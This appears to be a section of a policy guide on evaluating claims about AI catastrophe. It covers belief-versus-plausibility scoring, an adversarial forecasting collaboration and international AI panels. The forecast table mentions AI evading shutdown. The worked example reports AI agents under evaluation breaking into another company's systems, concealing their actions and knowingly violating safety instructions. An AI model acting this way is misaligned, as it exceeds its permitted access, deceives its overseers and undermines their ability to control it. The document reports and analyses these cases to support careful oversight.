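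The three questions also work for claims about danger. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. The simulations involved a conflict between two powers, roughly as in 1958 to 1962. The study is good evidence of what those models advocate in that setting. But it didn't test how a crisis would develop among today's several powers or how far leaders would defer to a machine, and whether AI makes nuclear war more likely also depends on both.

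An unsupported claim may still be true. Salaudeen and colleagues warned in September 2025 that solving Mathematical Olympiad problems does not show that an AI system has expert-level mathematical reasoning. They were right about the inference, but within about a year AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. An official who took "unsupported" to mean "false" would have badly misjudged where mathematics was heading. Reassuring claims need the same care. If a model fails a test of hacking ability, the result is much weaker evidence about its successors than about that model on that test.

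### Asking for the evidence on both sides

If a claim is about a disaster that has never happened, the office may have only an expert's estimate, with no test to compare with the claim. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that officials who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

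He explains the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, they might say one in three, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star. But they know only that between one and four of the six faces have a star, since they haven't seen the other three.

The Lohn brief calls the first of these last two figures belief and the second plausibility:

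belief = share of the evidence for the claim

plausibility = 1 − share of the evidence against it

Suppose an expert says that 30% of the evidence points toward a catastrophe, 20% points against it and 50% is undecided. Belief is then 30%, and plausibility is 80% because it includes the undecided evidence. The 50-point gap is what the expert doesn't know. Lohn's formula for probability leaves out the undecided evidence and gives 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%.

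Two experts can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. An expert who says 25% may have 25% of the evidence for catastrophe, 75% against and nothing undecided. Another may have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% undecided, which also gives 25%. An official who hears only the probability can't tell that the second expert knows almost nothing. This is useful to know because research could easily change the second estimate but would hardly affect the first.

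Plausibility is easy to misuse, because a danger that nobody has studied has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn thinks that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. But the 2% threshold from the earlier example applies to a probability, and an official who compared plausibility figures with it would have to take precautions against almost any danger that scientists had neglected.

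Combining several experts' answers is harder still. Suppose two experts both give the 30/20/50 split. If they worked from separate evidence, their agreement should count for something. One method, Yager's rule, multiplies the shares and treats any conflict between the experts as undecided:

belief = (0.3 × 0.3) + 2 × (0.3 × 0.5) = 39%

The first term covers the case where both experts' evidence points toward catastrophe, and the second covers the cases where one expert's evidence does and the other's is undecided. Another method, Dempster's rule, discards the cases where the experts' evidence conflicts and rescales the rest, which raises belief to 44%. But if both experts read the same articles, belief should stay at 30%, and Lohn recommends a third method, similar to averaging, that would keep it there. An aide therefore has to find out where the experts got their evidence before choosing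 a method.

Lohn admits that these rules sometimes give paradoxical results, and that officials should be as skeptical of the numbers an expert assigns to evidence as they are of the expert's probabilities. The two questions are still worth asking because experts give reasons when they answer. Officials will learn more from a skeptic who has to describe the evidence for catastrophe, or an alarmed researcher who has to describe the evidence against it, than from either one repeating a number.

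### When opponents work together

Lohn points out that two groups could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities 250 times apart, because they disagree about the evidence against it. To find out where the disagreement lies, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents investigate their dispute together.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. Participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers. Staff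 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

The project lasted eight weeks, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

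Views hardly moved. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. AI forecasters aren't unusually stubborn either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

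The participants and organisers thought of about 250 events that might settle part of the dispute, and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median answers for four of them, with the concerned group first and the skeptics second. (The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out to the group's overall estimate.)

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
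|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| The computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 23.1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

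The first event was the best for narrowing the gap. It depends on what METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concludes. If testers find all three abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If they don't, the concerned group would worry slightly less. Even so, the group's conclusion should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

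The third event would probably widen the gap. Both groups expect the researchers not to halve their estimates, and if they don't, the concerned group's median would rise to 32% while the skeptics' would stay the same. Economic growth, which people often mention in arguments about AI, made no difference to the typical member of either group.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics would respond to other superforecasters, and the concerned group to safety researchers. This is sensible if those people would change their minds only on good evidence, but an official shouldn't count each member who follows them as a separate opinion.

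The two sides disagreed less than their headline figures suggest. Both thought that AI better than humans at nearly all economically valuable thinking would probably arrive by 2100 (88% and 90%). Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as a huge fall in population or wellbeing, and the skeptics 30%. They differed most about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. One skeptic said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. An official may therefore be able to get both sides to agree on a precaution without first getting them to agree on a probability.

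Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One argued that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. Another replied, in effect, that worried people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past. The first reader's point would be stronger if skill at short-range forecasting were known to carry over to predicting extinction, but the institute later scored 38 questions and found no link between accuracy and worry. The project had only 22 participants, many of them chosen through one funder's contacts, so it is a better guide to what the arguments are about than to how most experts would respond to them.

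### Standing panels

Most offices couldn't run an eight-week exercise for every claim, but they can read the work of panels that governments set up to assess the evidence. A panel is most useful if it reports where its members disagree as well as what they all accept.

The usual model is the climate panel that Levy's deniers imitated. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the panel's authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. When they can't, they use fixed terms tied to ranges of probability and attach comments recording dissent. They may also describe alternative interpretations. A reader can then tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a dispute among the authors.

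The International AI Safety Report has a more limited purpose. Bengio led the 2025 edition, with 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. Bommasani calls it the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but says its main job is to gather research and identify existing agreement, not create more. It also includes work that hasn't been peer reviewed, and relies on its authors to pick good sources. An aide can use it to find the main studies on a risk quickly, but should still ask the three Stanford questions about any study that matters to a vote.

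The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel plans to publish every year, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, says such bodies need to be relevant to governments but free of their influence, and lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

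A panel's consensus can make a disputed choice easy to miss. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's 40 experts agreed on a definition of AI that leaves out the people who develop and train it. He notes that elsewhere in the same report, the experts attribute harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. If he is right, a reader who took the definition as neutral could overlook AI companies when deciding whom to regulate. A policymaker's office can check how a panel defines its main terms in a few minutes, and doing so would be worthwhile even if every member had approved the wording.

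Officials should also separate a panel's findings from what its leaders say about them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. In Lohn's terms, this is a statement about plausibility. It means the evidence against catastrophe is incomplete, and it leaves open how strong the evidence for it is. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) is similarly careful, but readers who miss the word "may" will take it as a stronger claim.

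Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is alarmed about AI. He can't dictate what dozens of other experts write, but because he has a role in both bodies, officials should count any agreement between them as somewhat less than two independent confirmations.

### One claim, taken through the checks

Suppose a campaigner tells a legislator in October 2026 that "the UN has found that we are losing control of AI". The legislator's aide has to find out how much of this is right. The times below are rough guesses, because researchers have timed only the lateral reading step.

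The aide begins by looking for the source, which might take 15 minutes. A search leads to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September 21 press release. It announces a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The source is genuine, but "the UN has found" is inaccurate because the UN doesn't approve the panel's findings. This step can fail if the aide mistakes 20 articles that repeat the press release for 20 confirmations.

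Next she reads the brief and compares the claim with the evidence, which might take two hours. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. As with GPQA, the evidence justifies some claims better than others:

- The claim that AI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation is well supported.
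- The claim that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions needs more than one incident. Bengio says in the press release that this wasn't an isolated observation, but he is speaking for himself there, so the aide should look at the wider research that the brief discusses.
- The claim that humans are losing control of AI in general goes well beyond the incident, which people managed to stop. The panel itself doesn't predict a severe loss of control, though it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

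The campaigner's claim is the third of these. The aide could still misjudge it, because the companies hold most of the records and she can't be sure the published account is complete.

The aide then emails one alarmed expert and one skeptical one to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. This takes an hour of work and perhaps a week of waiting. The alarmed expert might stress that the agents concealed their actions. The skeptic might reply that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, which is also the panel's default interpretation. Suppose the first expert puts the evidence for a wider loss of control at 30% and the evidence against at 20%, while the second puts them at 10% and 40%. Belief is then 30% for the first and 10% for the second, and plausibility, which is 100% minus the evidence against, is 80% and 60%. Both experts leave half undecided, so both should welcome more research.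 The figures may be little more than guesses, and the aide shouldn't combine them as if they were independent, since both experts are relying on the same account of the incident.

In the same email, she asks what each expert would expect to see in the next year or two if their own view were right. A good test would repeat the evaluation with ordinary security. If the agents still broke out, the skeptic could no longer attribute the result to careless security. If they didn't, that explanation would look better. But the companies might never run the test or publish the results, and the institute's experience suggests the results would change either expert's long-term estimate only slightly.

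The last step is to check whether a standing panel agrees with the claim, which would normally take about an hour. Here the claim came from a panel, so the aide needs a different panel. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out the year before the incident, so it can't cover it. A later edition might, but it would be only a partly independent check if Bengio also led it.

The aide has done about half a day's work over a week or more. She can tell the legislator that AI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems, that people stopped them, and that experts disagree about whether to blame poor security or the way companies train AI. That is already a good reason to require companies to report such incidents, and reporting would be useful even if the larger danger is small. If the vote is on Thursday, she has time for only the first two steps, but those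 are enough to correct the campaigner's claim.
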